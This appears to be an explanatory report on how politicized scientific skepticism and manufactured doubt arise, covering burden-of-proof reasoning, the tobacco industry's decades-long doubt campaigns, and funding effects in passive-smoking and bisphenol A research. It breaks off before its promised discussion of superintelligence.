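# How politicized scientific skepticism emerges: profit, ideology and identity in the tobacco, chemical and climate debates, and the case of superintelligence

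## What politicized skepticism is and how it is studied

Skepticism about a scientific or technical claim is politicized when someone expresses it in public for a purpose other than better understanding the question. The purpose may be to keep a product on the market, defeat a regulation or protect a group's standing. Historians and social scientists have studied politicized skepticism most closely in the disputes over tobacco and cancer, industrial chemicals and disease, and fossil fuels and climate change. People now suspect similar motives in arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree widely about how dangerous it would be, and large companies have a financial stake in the answer.

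Suppose an epidemiologist ends a paper on an industrial solvent with "the evidence is not yet conclusive." A month later, the company that makes the solvent, which faces a proposed limit on workers' exposure, repeats the sentence in a letter to the regulator. The sentence is accurate in both places. The epidemiologist wants someone to do another study, while the company may want to delay the limit until that study is done. A reader who sees only the sentence cannot tell which purpose it serves and could guess wrong either way, because the epidemiologist may consult for the industry and the company's toxicologist may sincerely believe it.

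Both halves of this pair are common. In *SCAMming environmental policy*, the sociologist William Freudenburg points out that science can answer yes, no or maybe, and that the great majority of studies end in "maybe," which is why so many papers close with a call for further research. On the corporate side, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes litigation over allegedly addictive design in which experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products. That may have been a fair reading of the evidence, but it also suited the defendants.

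### Doubt, denial and ignorance

Intellectual skepticism is doubt that someone voices to understand a question better, and science depends on it. Only its purpose separates it from politicized skepticism, so a politically motivated doubt can still be correct, and one person can have both purposes at once. A company can also quote an honest researcher's caveat for ends the researcher never intended, so the label "politicized" fits the use of a statement better than the statement itself.

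Some scholars instead distinguish denial from skepticism by its style, since deniers repeatedly use conspiracy theories and personal attacks and avoid peer review. In *Denialism as Applied Skepticism*, Slater, Huxster and colleagues reject this sharp division. They argue that even if deniers resemble one another, denial can still be a form of skepticism, and that skepticism is not a virtue in itself because doubt is justified on some topics and unjustified on others. They compare organized denial with philosophical skepticism. Descartes asked how anyone can be sure of not dreaming, much as a climate contrarian asks how anyone can be sure that scientists are not conspiring. Neither has to offer evidence that the scenario is real, because raising it is often enough to make a listener less confident. Slater and colleagues still use the word "denial" for climate contrarians because scientists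 know that humans are warming the planet. Whether a doubt is warranted is a separate question from why someone voices it, and much of the confusion in this field comes from using evidence about one to answer the other.

The narrower term "manufactured doubt" refers to doubt that an interested party deliberately produces, funds or spreads. The Erb Institute's *Sowing doubt and undermining science* (2020), which presents research by Thomas Lyon and Mireille Chiroleu-Assouline, treats it as a form of corporate political action, like campaign contributions and lobbying but less noticed. Manufactured doubt need not involve false claims. In a conversation with Galison, the historian Robert Proctor uses the phrase "distraction science" for research that the tobacco industry supported to help disguise the harm of its product. The companies could call for more research and claim to be acting in the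 name of science.

Proctor calls the wider field agnotology, the study of culturally produced ignorance. The linguist Iain Boal coined the word for him in 1992. In the opening essay of Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008), Proctor distinguishes ignorance that nobody has yet removed, ignorance that results from selective attention, and ignorance that someone engineers as a strategy. The effects of selective attention can be mistaken for a deliberate campaign. European colonizers brought home quinine and the potato but mostly left behind what women in the colonies knew about plants that induce abortion. Proctor says that nobody may well ever have decided to suppress that knowledge. It stayed behind because states that wanted growing populations had no use for it. Gaps in knowledge about a product's harms can arise in the same way, so a gap alone is poor evidence of a campaign.

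The anthropologist Glenn Stone objects to the word because campaigns such as the tobacco industry's produce confusion more than ignorance. He is probably right about the cases in this report. Most smokers in 1960 had heard that cigarettes might cause cancer, and the industry gave them a reason to think the question was still open.

### Denying a risk, doubting its cause, disputing its remedy

A person who says the planet is not warming denies a risk. Someone who accepts the warming but attributes it to the sun doubts the cause. Someone who accepts that emissions cause the warming but argues that a carbon tax would cost more than it saves disputes a remedy. People conflate these positions in public debate, although different evidence bears on each. Temperature records show whether the planet is warming, while identifying the cause takes physics and statistics. Whether a carbon tax is justified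 depends on economics and on how much weight one gives to people not yet born, so scientific consensus (broad agreement among researchers in a field, reached through evidence and criticism) cannot settle it. Counting every opponent of a carbon tax as a climate skeptic therefore inflates the number of skeptics and is unfair to opponents who accept the science.

Interested parties do move between the positions, though, while keeping the same policy conclusion. Shermer lists tactics that other industries inherited from the tobacco industry, including denying the problem, minimizing it, calling for more evidence and shifting the blame. In *Science for Sale*, the epidemiologist David Michaels (2020) describes how industry retreats in small steps. It first says there is too little proof of harm, and later that there is "not enough proof of enough harm."

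### Profit, ideology and identity

Profit, ideology and identity produce politicized skepticism in different ways. Profit gives a company whose product is under threat a reason to pay for studies, experts and advertisements that create doubt, and the more the product earns, the more the company can afford to spend.

Ideology, meaning political beliefs such as opposition to government regulation, also leads people with no money at stake to dispute a risk. It creates demand for doubt as well, because people who dislike regulation have a reason to welcome claims that a proposed rule rests on shaky science.

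Group identity creates demand for doubt and then sustains it. Once a position on a factual question marks someone as a member of a group, people tend to judge evidence in ways that keep them in agreement with their group, a tendency called identity-protective reasoning. Slater and colleagues cite work by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and others finding that whether people accept someone as a trustworthy expert often depends on whether that person's views fit their own cultural outlook. A contrarian with modest credentials can therefore persuade an audience that already wants to hear contrarian views.

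Profit, ideology and identity can each act alone. American campaigns against the teaching of evolution have run for a century, though no industry's sales depended on the outcome. When a manufacturer contests an exposure limit for a solvent that hardly anyone outside the trade has heard of, the dispute involves profit but not voters' identities. In the climate debate, all three forces act together. Which forces are present should affect how long doubt lasts. Doubt sustained only by profit should fade when the company changes its product or loses in court, but doubt that has become a sign of belonging to a group can outlive the people who funded it.

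### The burden of proof and its two errors

A regulator who has to decide before the evidence is complete can err by restricting something harmless (a false positive, or Type I error) or by permitting something harmful (a false negative, or Type II error). The European Environment Agency counts most of the case histories in its two volumes on early warnings as false negatives, in which someone gave a warning and nobody took preventive action.

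The burden of proof is the rule that determines who must produce evidence, and how much, before the default changes. Freudenburg recounts that on December 21, 2004, a US federal task force "could not be sure" that prescription drugs imported from Canada would be safe, and recommended that importing them remain illegal. The next day, the US Forest Service decided it could not be sure that logging would harm the environment, and dropped its requirement for environmental impact statements in forest plans. Uncertainty counted against the drugs but in favor of logging, and either decision could have gone the other way under the other agency's rule.

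In ordinary statistical practice, a researcher assumes there is no effect and gives up that assumption only if the data would be surprising without one, usually accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. This limits false alarms well but may do little to prevent real effects from being missed. Suppose a regulator tests 100 chemicals, 20 of them harmful, with a test that has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 50 percent chance of missing a real harm. The test will flag about 10 of the harmful chemicals and 4 of the harmless ones. It will pass the other 86, including about 10 that are harmful. The maker of any of those 86 can truthfully tell a legislator that testing found no significant effect. *Science for the Environment* (2017) makes the general point that a policy designed to avoid one type of error may make other errors more likely and expose the public to danger.

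How much proof to require depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that a product is harmful, H the loss from permitting a harmful product, and R the loss from restricting a harmless one. Permitting the product has an expected loss of p × H and restricting it an expected loss of (1 − p) × R, so restriction is better whenever p is greater than R / (R + H). If permitting a harmful product would be 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the threshold is 5 percent. Someone who insists on being 95 percent sure of harm before any restriction is acting as though restricting a harmless product were 19 times as bad as permitting a harmful one. (The 95 percent confidence level that scientists report is a property of the test, not the probability that the product is harmful.) The formula leaves out the value of waiting to learn more, and people argue about H and R as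 much as about p. But it shows that demanding proof before restriction involves a judgment about how bad each mistake would be, which the person demanding it seldom states.

False positives also do harm. Poul Harremoës, who chaired the editorial team for the agency's first volume, told edie in *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* that over-precaution can lead to lost innovation and lost lines of research. Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a serious risk before they have proof, go further. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* grants that no reasonable person could object to the weak versions, but warns that the strong ones would require a fundamental rethinking of regulatory policy.

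*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, examined the charge that precaution leads regulators to chase minor or imaginary risks. Dialogue Earth reported that, of 88 cases critics had labeled unfounded scares, the review found 4 that were false alarms and about a third in which the evidence pointed to a real risk. These results measure the critics' accuracy better than the regulators', because the review sampled accusations, whereas a count of needless rules would have to start from all the rules.

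Demanding certainty, then, favors whoever gains from delay. If a rule would cut a company's profit by $100 million a year, a $20 million campaign that delays the rule by one year pays for itself five times over, even if nobody believes that the product is safe. Slater and colleagues compare the dispute to a game in which advocates of regulation need a win, in the form of enough convinced citizens, while their opponents can often settle for a tie. Freudenburg adds that an industry in this position does not need regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation by the regulated industry for its own benefit, because it only needs the agency to keep waiting. *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, an academic article on the same tactic, argues that because most findings are probabilistic, a demand for unambiguous justification can defeat most regulations or postpone them, often for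 decades.

Demanding strong evidence can be a stalling tactic, but people with nothing to gain from delay also do it, out of professional habit or a considered view about the consequences of error. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* lists two sources of resistance to precaution: vested interests, and scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that an exposure causes harm. The law professor Jason Johnston said in an interview with the University of Virginia School of Law that scientists disagree about the policy consequences of different errors and express those disagreements in what they choose to publish.

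### What the evidence can show

The wording of a doubt does not reveal its purpose, so researchers look for other evidence. The most direct evidence of intent comes from internal documents that litigation forced companies to disclose, such as the 1969 tobacco memo with the line "Doubt is our product." Project Syndicate's *Manufacturing Scientific Uncertainty* bases its case against the cigarette makers on such documents, which reveal concerted attacks on public health science and scientists. These documents show what their writers intended, but not whether the public believed them. They are also available mainly where injured people found a company to sue and lawyers who would take the case. An industry that nobody has sued may therefore look better than tobacco only because its files are still private.

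Funding records, such as tax filings and disclosure statements, show that a company gave money to a think tank or laboratory, but not what effect the money had. The sponsor may have paid people to reach a conclusion, or it may have helped people who already held that conclusion to publicize it. Donors who give through intermediaries may not appear in the records.

Text analysis works on a larger scale. Researchers code hundreds of documents by the position each one takes, and can then compare what a company's scientists wrote internally with what its advertisements told the public. A wide gap between the two is hard to explain innocently. Where only the public statements exist, researchers can still trace a pattern of doubt across years and speakers, but the codes don't distinguish an epidemiologist from a solvent maker who writes the same sentence.

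Researchers use surveys to study the audience for doubt rather than its suppliers. Surveys can show whether party or worldview predicts belief about a risk, and whether the gap between groups has grown. They are less able to explain the gap, which may come from what party leaders say or which newspapers people read. Some respondents may also be reporting their loyalties more than their beliefs.

Experiments can isolate a cause. Slater and colleagues sorted denialist messages by form (a pointed question or a flat assertion) and by content (a general attack on science or a specific challenge), then ran two studies of how much each kind lowered belief in particular scientific claims. Their results suggest that assertions lower belief more than questions do. Earlier experiments combined many talking points in one message, so they showed that the combination lowered belief in human-caused climate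 change but not which points were responsible. But reading one message in a controlled study is unlike real life, where people may see advertisements for thirty years.

None of these methods can show what would have happened without the campaign. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann raised this problem with *Merchants of Doubt*, the 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway that did most to make the subject famous. He argued that the book assumes policy would have followed once people understood the science. But governments often fail to act on well-understood problems because the remedy is expensive or the people who would lose from it are powerful. Proof that a company set out to delay a law therefore doesn't show that the law would otherwise have passed.

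## How the tobacco industry organized doubt

The tobacco companies left a fuller record of manufactured doubt than any other industry. Their campaign began as a response to the discovery that smoking was linked to lung cancer. In 1950, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published case-control studies of the disease. In such a study, researchers compare the histories of people who have a disease with those of people who don't.

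Doll and Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer to 649 men of similar age who were in hospital for other reasons. Nearly every man in postwar London smoked, so the useful number was the nonsmokers. There were 2 among the cancer patients and 27 in the comparison group. The odds of being a smoker were therefore 647 to 2 in one group and 622 to 27 in the other, or about 14 times higher among the men with cancer. For a rare disease, this ratio is close to the relative risk, meaning how many times likelier smokers are than nonsmokers to develop it. (With only 2 nonsmoking patients, 14 is a rough figure.)

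A careful scientist could still object that sick people may misremember how much they smoked, or that some third factor might lead people both to smoke and to get cancer. In late 1953, Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice produced cancers in more than 40 percent of them. Newspapers gave this experiment far more attention than the earlier studies of hospital patients.

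### The Plaza meeting and the "Frank Statement"

On December 15, 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They turned to the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, which described the cancer link as "a serious problem of public relations" in a memo quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*. The firm's head, John Hill, convinced the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The advice was shrewd because a scientist's doubts that cigarettes cause cancer would carry more weight than denials from cigarette makers, whose motive was obvious.

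On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers, with an estimated 43 million readers. *TIRC Announced*, a document from the industry archive, reproduces the text. The companies began with the experiments on mice. Only later did they discuss the human statistics, which they said "could apply with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life. They cited unnamed "distinguished authorities" for the claims that lung cancer has many possible causes, that experts disagreed about the cause, and that nobody had proved smoking to be one. The first two claims were true in January 1954, and whether the third was true depended on what counted as proof.

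The companies then said they accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business." They also announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, promising to put a respected scientist in charge and appoint a board of disinterested advisers. This gave worried smokers a reason to wait for the committee's results before quitting.

### What the research committee paid for

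According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, Hill and Knowlton ran the committee, whose offices were one floor below the firm's in the Empire State Building. The committee's scientific head, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who had once led the country's main cancer charity. The tobacco companies chose the advisory board, and none of its original members was known to favor the view that cigarettes cause lung cancer.

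The sugar industry had already set up a research foundation in 1943, and in 1954 the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* credits the sugar industry with inventing many of the methods. Through Hockett, the tobacco companies had access to the sugar industry's experience, but his hiring doesn't show how much they took from it.

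Little testified in 1960 that the committee had sponsored no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke causes cancer. This reasoning was circular, since studying the smoke was one way to find out whether it causes cancer. He said the committee had also sponsored no epidemiology, and he refused to support animal experiments because he thought they were relevant only to animals.

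The committee did pay for research on cancer and heart disease more broadly. In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants from the committee, by then renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, only one in six said their work had anything to do with the link between smoking and health. Most of those surveyed believed that smoking causes serious disease. An honest biologist studying heredity or viruses could supply what Proctor calls distraction science, so the companies did not need to corrupt these scientists.

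Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the industry's whole program was based on creating financial ties with academics. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) uses leaked documents from Brown and Williamson and its parent company to describe how lawyers also helped choose some research projects. A company that wanted only to learn whether its product was dangerous would have had little reason to involve lawyers in those choices. In 1970, Philip Morris's director of research wrote that the companies were "interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease.

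### Other causes of cancer

In 1972, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described its strategy of nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it." He complained that the public needed something more definite to believe, and proposed two other explanations for the diseases that people blame on smoking. One was that many factors contribute to them. The other, the constitutional hypothesis, was that smokers differ from nonsmokers in some inborn way that also makes them prone to cancer.

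Ronald Fisher, perhaps the most important statistician of the century, had once advocated the constitutional hypothesis. He also consulted for the British tobacco industry. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out what the hypothesis would require. Suppose smoking is harmless and a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share a of smokers and a share b of nonsmokers carry the gene, smokers will have (1 + a(k − 1)) / (1 + b(k − 1)) times the risk of nonsmokers. This ratio cannot exceed a/b, however large k is. Smokers had about nine times the risk, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10 percent of nonsmokers carried it, at least 90 percent of smokers would have to.

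Nobody had found anything like such a gene. A gene also could not easily explain why smokers who had quit had a lower risk, since quitting does not change a person's genes. Although Fisher received consulting fees, his objection was intellectual skepticism that researchers could test. Thirteen years after Cornfield's answer, Panzer recommended promoting the same idea to the public to sustain opinions that favored the industry.

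### Supplying the other side

The industry also needed journalists. Reporters followed the ordinary rules of fairness when they quoted an epidemiologist and then asked Little for a response, but readers could easily conclude that scientists were evenly divided. In 1955, Edward R. Murrow, the best-known television journalist in the country, asked Little what would happen if researchers found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes. Little replied that the committee would make the finding public immediately. *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* also describes an industry-sponsored book that had appeared by 1960 and brought favorable news coverage.

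According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, marketing staff probably wrote the 1969 Brown and Williamson memo. They wanted to print arguments about smoking and health in cigarette advertisements, and called doubt "the best means of competing with the 'body of fact'" in the public's mind. The company developed such advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups.

The memo is good evidence of a plan to create a controversy, but it doesn't reliably show what the company knew, even though people often read it as a confession. It also says that a controversy would make it possible to "put across the real facts," and a related list of objectives calls the cancer link a "false conviction." The writers may have believed this, or they may have written what their superiors wanted to read.

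Reports by company scientists are better evidence of what the companies knew. In 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958, a British American Tobacco scientist visited experts inside and outside the industry in the United States and Canada, and reported that all but one believed smoking causes lung cancer. In 1962, the Reynolds chemist Alan Rodgman described the evidence against cigarettes as "overwhelming" and the evidence for them as "scant." He added that the company had left much of its own data unpublished because the data concerned carcinogens.

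The following year, Reynolds told an elementary school teacher in a letter that medical science had been unable to establish a direct causal link between smoking and any human disease. The company sent a similar letter to a school principal in 1990. Some executives were probably sincere at the start. An industry lawyer recalled that in 1953 many of them expected the charges against smoking to prove false. It is much harder to believe that executives are sincere after their company's own chemists have told it the evidence is overwhelming.

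### The second campaign

Cigarette makers could argue that smokers had chosen the risk, but that argument did not apply to a waitress who breathed her customers' smoke. If secondhand smoke caused disease, governments had a strong reason to ban smoking in workplaces and restaurants, and smokers would then have fewer chances to smoke. The European Environment Agency describes the industry's response, which began in the 1970s, as history repeating itself.

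The companies again paid for research through a body with a neutral name, the Center for Indoor Air Research. According to *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, Philip Morris's global strategy called for regional teams of "independent" experts under a coordinating scientist and American lawyers. Consultants in Southeast Asia received their fees through a Washington law firm and attended at least 34 conferences between 1988 and 1990. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* reports that the companies encouraged these consultants to seek research assignments from government bodies, which would make them look more credible.

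In the United States, the main threat to the industry was a risk assessment by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris designed a "sand in the gears" strategy, which Thomas Bliley, a congressman from Virginia, helped carry out. By their account, the strategy delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992.

Philip Morris then challenged the standard of proof. Its public relations firms helped form The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, a front group (an organization that presents itself as independent while an interested party pays for or directs it). The coalition looked like a grassroots body of scientists and policymakers who opposed "junk science." Ong and Glantz (2001), in *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"*, found that the company recruited other industries and took up other issues to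 obscure its own role. A general campaign for "sound science" also suited chemical manufacturers, who had their own disputes with regulators. They had already drafted rules for "good epidemiology practices," which Philip Morris adapted and promoted at seminars in the United States, Europe and China.

The adapted rules would have set a minimum size for a risk to count, and the company wanted that minimum to be higher than the risk scientists had found for secondhand smoke. Studies put the relative risk of lung cancer from living with a smoker at roughly 1.2 to 1.3, while the company favored a threshold of 2. If 1 in 10,000 nonsmokers dies of lung cancer each year and exposure raises that risk by a quarter, there would be 1,000 extra deaths a year among 40 million exposed people. A regulator who followed the rule would have to disregard those deaths.

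The company had a point, because small relative risks deserve more suspicion than large ones. By Cornfield's reasoning, a hidden factor would need to be only 1.25 times as common among exposed people to produce a relative risk of 1.25, and many differences between households are that large. But scientists already knew, apart from these studies, that tobacco smoke causes cancer in people who inhale a lot of it. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) explains that a full assessment considers all the evidence about a toxin, and that Philip Morris's approach ignored everything except the epidemiology.

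R. J. Reynolds appealed to politics more directly. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) describes "Get Government Off Our Back," a coalition that the company created in 1994 to fight federal regulation of tobacco. The company kept its involvement secret and so drew support from the public and from legislators. Many people who disliked regulation did not want to defend cigarettes, and they could support the coalition without doing so.

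### What the campaigns achieved

Cigarette sales per American adult fell in 1953 and 1954, then recovered and climbed to a peak of about 4,300 a year in 1963, or nearly 12 a day. In January 1954, 41 percent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and in September 1999, 92 percent did. The campaign's effort to persuade the public that cigarettes are safe eventually failed, but only after decades. The US surgeon general's advisory committee concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In a study that Reynolds commissioned in 1970, 68 percent of smokers either agreed that smoking in moderation is safe or didn't know.

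In court, the companies eventually reversed their argument and said smokers had always known the danger. Proctor, who has testified against them, summarized their new position as "everyone knew but no one had proof" in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). The companies' own 1970 study is evidence against this position, which would have let them escape blame for both the product and the years they spent defending it.

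Smoking declined slowly, from about 42 percent of American adults in 1965 to about 23 percent in 1999 and about 11 percent in the early 2020s. The industry's campaign on secondhand smoke delayed restrictions but did not prevent them. California banned smoking in most indoor workplaces from 1995, and Ireland extended its ban to pubs in 2004.

The companies suffered their larger defeats in court. In 1998, they settled with 46 states that had sued or threatened to sue over the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to release internal documents. They immediately raised cigarette prices, so smokers paid much of the settlement. Settlements in this period also closed the Tobacco Institute, the research council and the Center for Indoor Air Research, as *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* recounts.

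In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a federal racketeering case, filed by the government in 1999, that the companies had defrauded the public. CNNMoney (2006) reported that she traced the conspiracy back to the Plaza meeting. *Making Sense of the DOJ Ruling* quotes her 1,683-page opinion, in which she wrote that the companies had sold lethal products "with zeal, with deception." An appeals court had already limited the remedies she could impose, so the government could not recover the profits from the fraud, but she could order the companies to publish corrections. They fought the corrections meant for store displays for 16 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*. The signs went up in October 2023, nearly seventy years after the "Frank Statement." One carried the statement that smoking kills 1,200 Americans a day, according to the U.S.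 Department of Justice's *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements*.

### How much of the delay came from doubt

The doubt campaign can't be to blame for all the smoking that followed 1954. Nicotine addiction would have kept many people smoking even if the companies had admitted the harm that year. By 1999, nearly everyone accepted that smoking causes lung cancer, yet almost a quarter of adults still smoked. In a 2015 national survey, about two-thirds of smokers wanted to quit, but only about 7 percent had recently succeeded.

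Smoking rates among health workers are a rough test of whether knowing the evidence leads people to smoke less. Among American physicians, the rate fell from about 19 percent in 1974 to about 3 percent in 1990–91, far below the rate for other adults, which suggests that understanding the evidence helps. But among registered nurses, who had also seen what smoking does to patients, the rate fell only from about 32 to 18 percent. Income, working conditions and whether colleagues smoke must matter too.

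Advertising is harder to separate from doubt because both gave smokers reasons to keep smoking. Filtered and "light" cigarettes offered worried smokers an alternative to quitting, although they were no safer in practice. By 2006, roughly 80 percent of American smokers bought light brands, according to an anti-tobacco lawyer quoted by CNNMoney. Addiction also made doubt more effective, since people who find quitting painful have a strong motive to believe that the evidence is still unsettled, so nobody can neatly divide the delay between doubt and addiction.

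Lobbying could work without anyone doubting the science. When Congress required health warnings on cigarette packs in 1965, the industry secured mild wording and a ban on states requiring stronger warnings. *Our Reach Is Wide by Any Corporate Standard* (Tesler and Malone, 2010) describes how tobacco companies helped defeat President Clinton's health plan, which would have raised the cigarette tax. Even the two-and-a-half-year delay at the EPA, one of the few that anyone has measured, came more from political and administrative pressure than from persuading scientists.

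Public institutions share some of the blame. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, accuses government, universities and health organizations of wanting money for endless research instead of acting. The National Cancer Institute spent years trying to develop a less hazardous cigarette and invited tobacco representatives onto the planning committee. Its officials thought they needed the companies' expertise and cooperation, so they had their own reasons to pursue a plan under which people would keep smoking.

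Doubt probably mattered most between 1954 and 1964, when cigarette sales recovered even though American health authorities had begun to blame smoking for disease. Surgeon General Leroy Burney said in 1957 that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer, but the Surgeon General's advisory committee did not publish its comprehensive report until 1964. After that, addiction and lobbying likely protected the companies more than doubt did, though doubt remained useful in court, where juries had to decide whether cigarettes had caused a particular person's cancer.

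### Doubt without a party

Belief that smoking is harmful never split sharply by party. By 1999, 92 percent of the public accepted it, so if the public were divided into two equal parties, the gap between them could not have exceeded 16 points, even if every doubter belonged to the same party. In earlier decades, the industry's defenders in Congress came from both parties and often from tobacco-growing states, where farmers' incomes depended on the crop. Both parties also included smokers and people who wanted them to quit. Americans did argue along political lines about cigarette taxes and smoking bans, but they were disagreeing about how to respond to the harm.

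Profit therefore sustained the campaign for more than forty years with little help from group identity. As a result, when the companies gave up the argument, no large group of Americans took it up on their behalf. In October 1999, Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer. The company was still protecting itself against lawsuits, and a few months later its representatives wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, denying that this was an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

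## How selective funding misleads without fraud

Few industries have had to release their files, as the tobacco companies did, but anyone can sort published papers by sponsor and compare their conclusions. Researchers use the term "funding effect" for a statistical link between who pays for a study and what it concludes. This link can be very strong even if nobody has faked a result.

### Measuring the funding effect

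*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) compared 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Thirty-one of the reviews had authors with ties to the tobacco industry, and 29 of those concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. When Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer review status, an industry tie still predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 16 to 477.

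The interval is wide partly because only two of the industry-linked reviews found harm. The odds ratio is also easy to misread. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reviews by affiliated authors were 88 times more likely to find no harm, but 94 percent of them found no harm, compared with 13 percent of the other reviews, a ratio of about seven. The odds (29 to 2 against 10 to 65 before adjustment) differ far more than the probabilities because finding no harm was a common outcome, unlike lung cancer.

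A ratio of seven is still striking, because the reviewers had much the same studies to read. It doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, though, since the companies may have picked reviewers who were already doubters. Three-quarters of the reviews didn't disclose their funding, so readers often couldn't take the sponsor into account.

The gap is even wider for bisphenol A, which mimics the hormone estrogen and is used in polycarbonate plastic and the linings of food cans. Vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, found 115 animal studies of low doses, of which 94 reported significant effects. "Low" meant less than 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, which US regulators treated as the lowest harmful dose. Vom Saal (2005), in *Low-dose BPA*, divided the studies by funder and found that 94 of the 104 government-funded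 studies reported effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. If each industry study had also had a 90 percent chance of finding an effect, the odds against all 11 finding none would be more than a billion to one.

Luck therefore can't explain the gap, but the design of the experiments might. Many of the studies that found no effect used a strain of rat that responds poorly to estrogen. Vom Saal and Welshons (2006), in *Large effects from small exposures*, also criticize studies that had no positive control, a group of animals given a chemical already known to have the effect. If those animals don't react either, the experiment could not have detected an effect of bisphenol A. A laboratory could carefully run an experiment that can't detect the effect, report every number correctly and still find no effect.

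Vom Saal, a biologist at the University of Missouri, had helped start this dispute when his laboratory reported effects in mice at very low doses. Rochelle Tyl, who directed some of the studies that his side criticized, defended them in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009) by distinguishing exploratory research from the standardized tests that companies submit to regulators. If industry mostly pays for standardized tests and governments mostly pay for exploratory research, study type explains some of the funding effect.

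The government-funded total may also be too high. Journals prefer positive findings, and a researcher who measures 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive. *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health* covers eight low-dose studies that the US Food and Drug Administration had assessed between 2009 and 2013. All eight reported harm, but the agency dismissed seven, for reasons such as unclear reporting, too few doses or too few replicates. A funding effect shows that two groups of studies disagree, but finding out which group is wrong requires examining their methods.

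Sponsors can pay for summaries as well as experiments. The American Plastics Council funded a review by the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis that called the evidence for low-dose effects of bisphenol A very weak. Vom Saal and Hughes (2006), in *Bisphenol A*, objected that the review covered only 19 studies, against a later total of 115. That comparison is a little unfair, since the review stopped at April 2002 and many of the 115 came later. Claude Hughes apparently helped write the review he later attacked, which lists a C. Hughes as an author. If so, taking part in an industry-funded review did not stop him from reaching the opposite conclusion.

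### How accurate studies can support a false belief

A sponsor can mislead people without influencing any study if it can influence which studies they see. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of this. Scientists in the model try to find out whether a new action succeeds slightly more or slightly less often than a familiar one, which succeeds half the time. The new action might be a medical treatment that some doctors are willing to try and others are not.

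Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new action is better, and tries it only if that belief is above 50 percent. They share their results with their neighbors in a network and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the new odds of a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under that hypothesis than under its rival.

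Suppose the new action really succeeds 60 percent of the time and the rival hypothesis is that it succeeds 40 percent of the time. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of the truth by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A study with s successes in n trials therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5^(2s − n).

The average study of 10 trials has 6 successes, which would raise someone's confidence in the truth from 50 percent to 69 percent. But some studies will have only 4 successes by chance. One such study multiplies the odds by 1.5^(−2), or about 0.44, and lowers the same person's confidence from 50 percent to 31 percent. A second lowers it to 16.5 percent and a third to 8 percent.

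The number of such studies depends on their size. A study of 10 trials has successes in fewer than half of them about 16.6 percent of the time, while a study of 100 trials does so only about 1.7 percent of the time. If scientists split 1,000 observations into 100 studies of 10 trials, about 17 will point the wrong way. If they split the same observations into 10 studies of 100 trials, the expected number is about 0.2, so there will usually be none.

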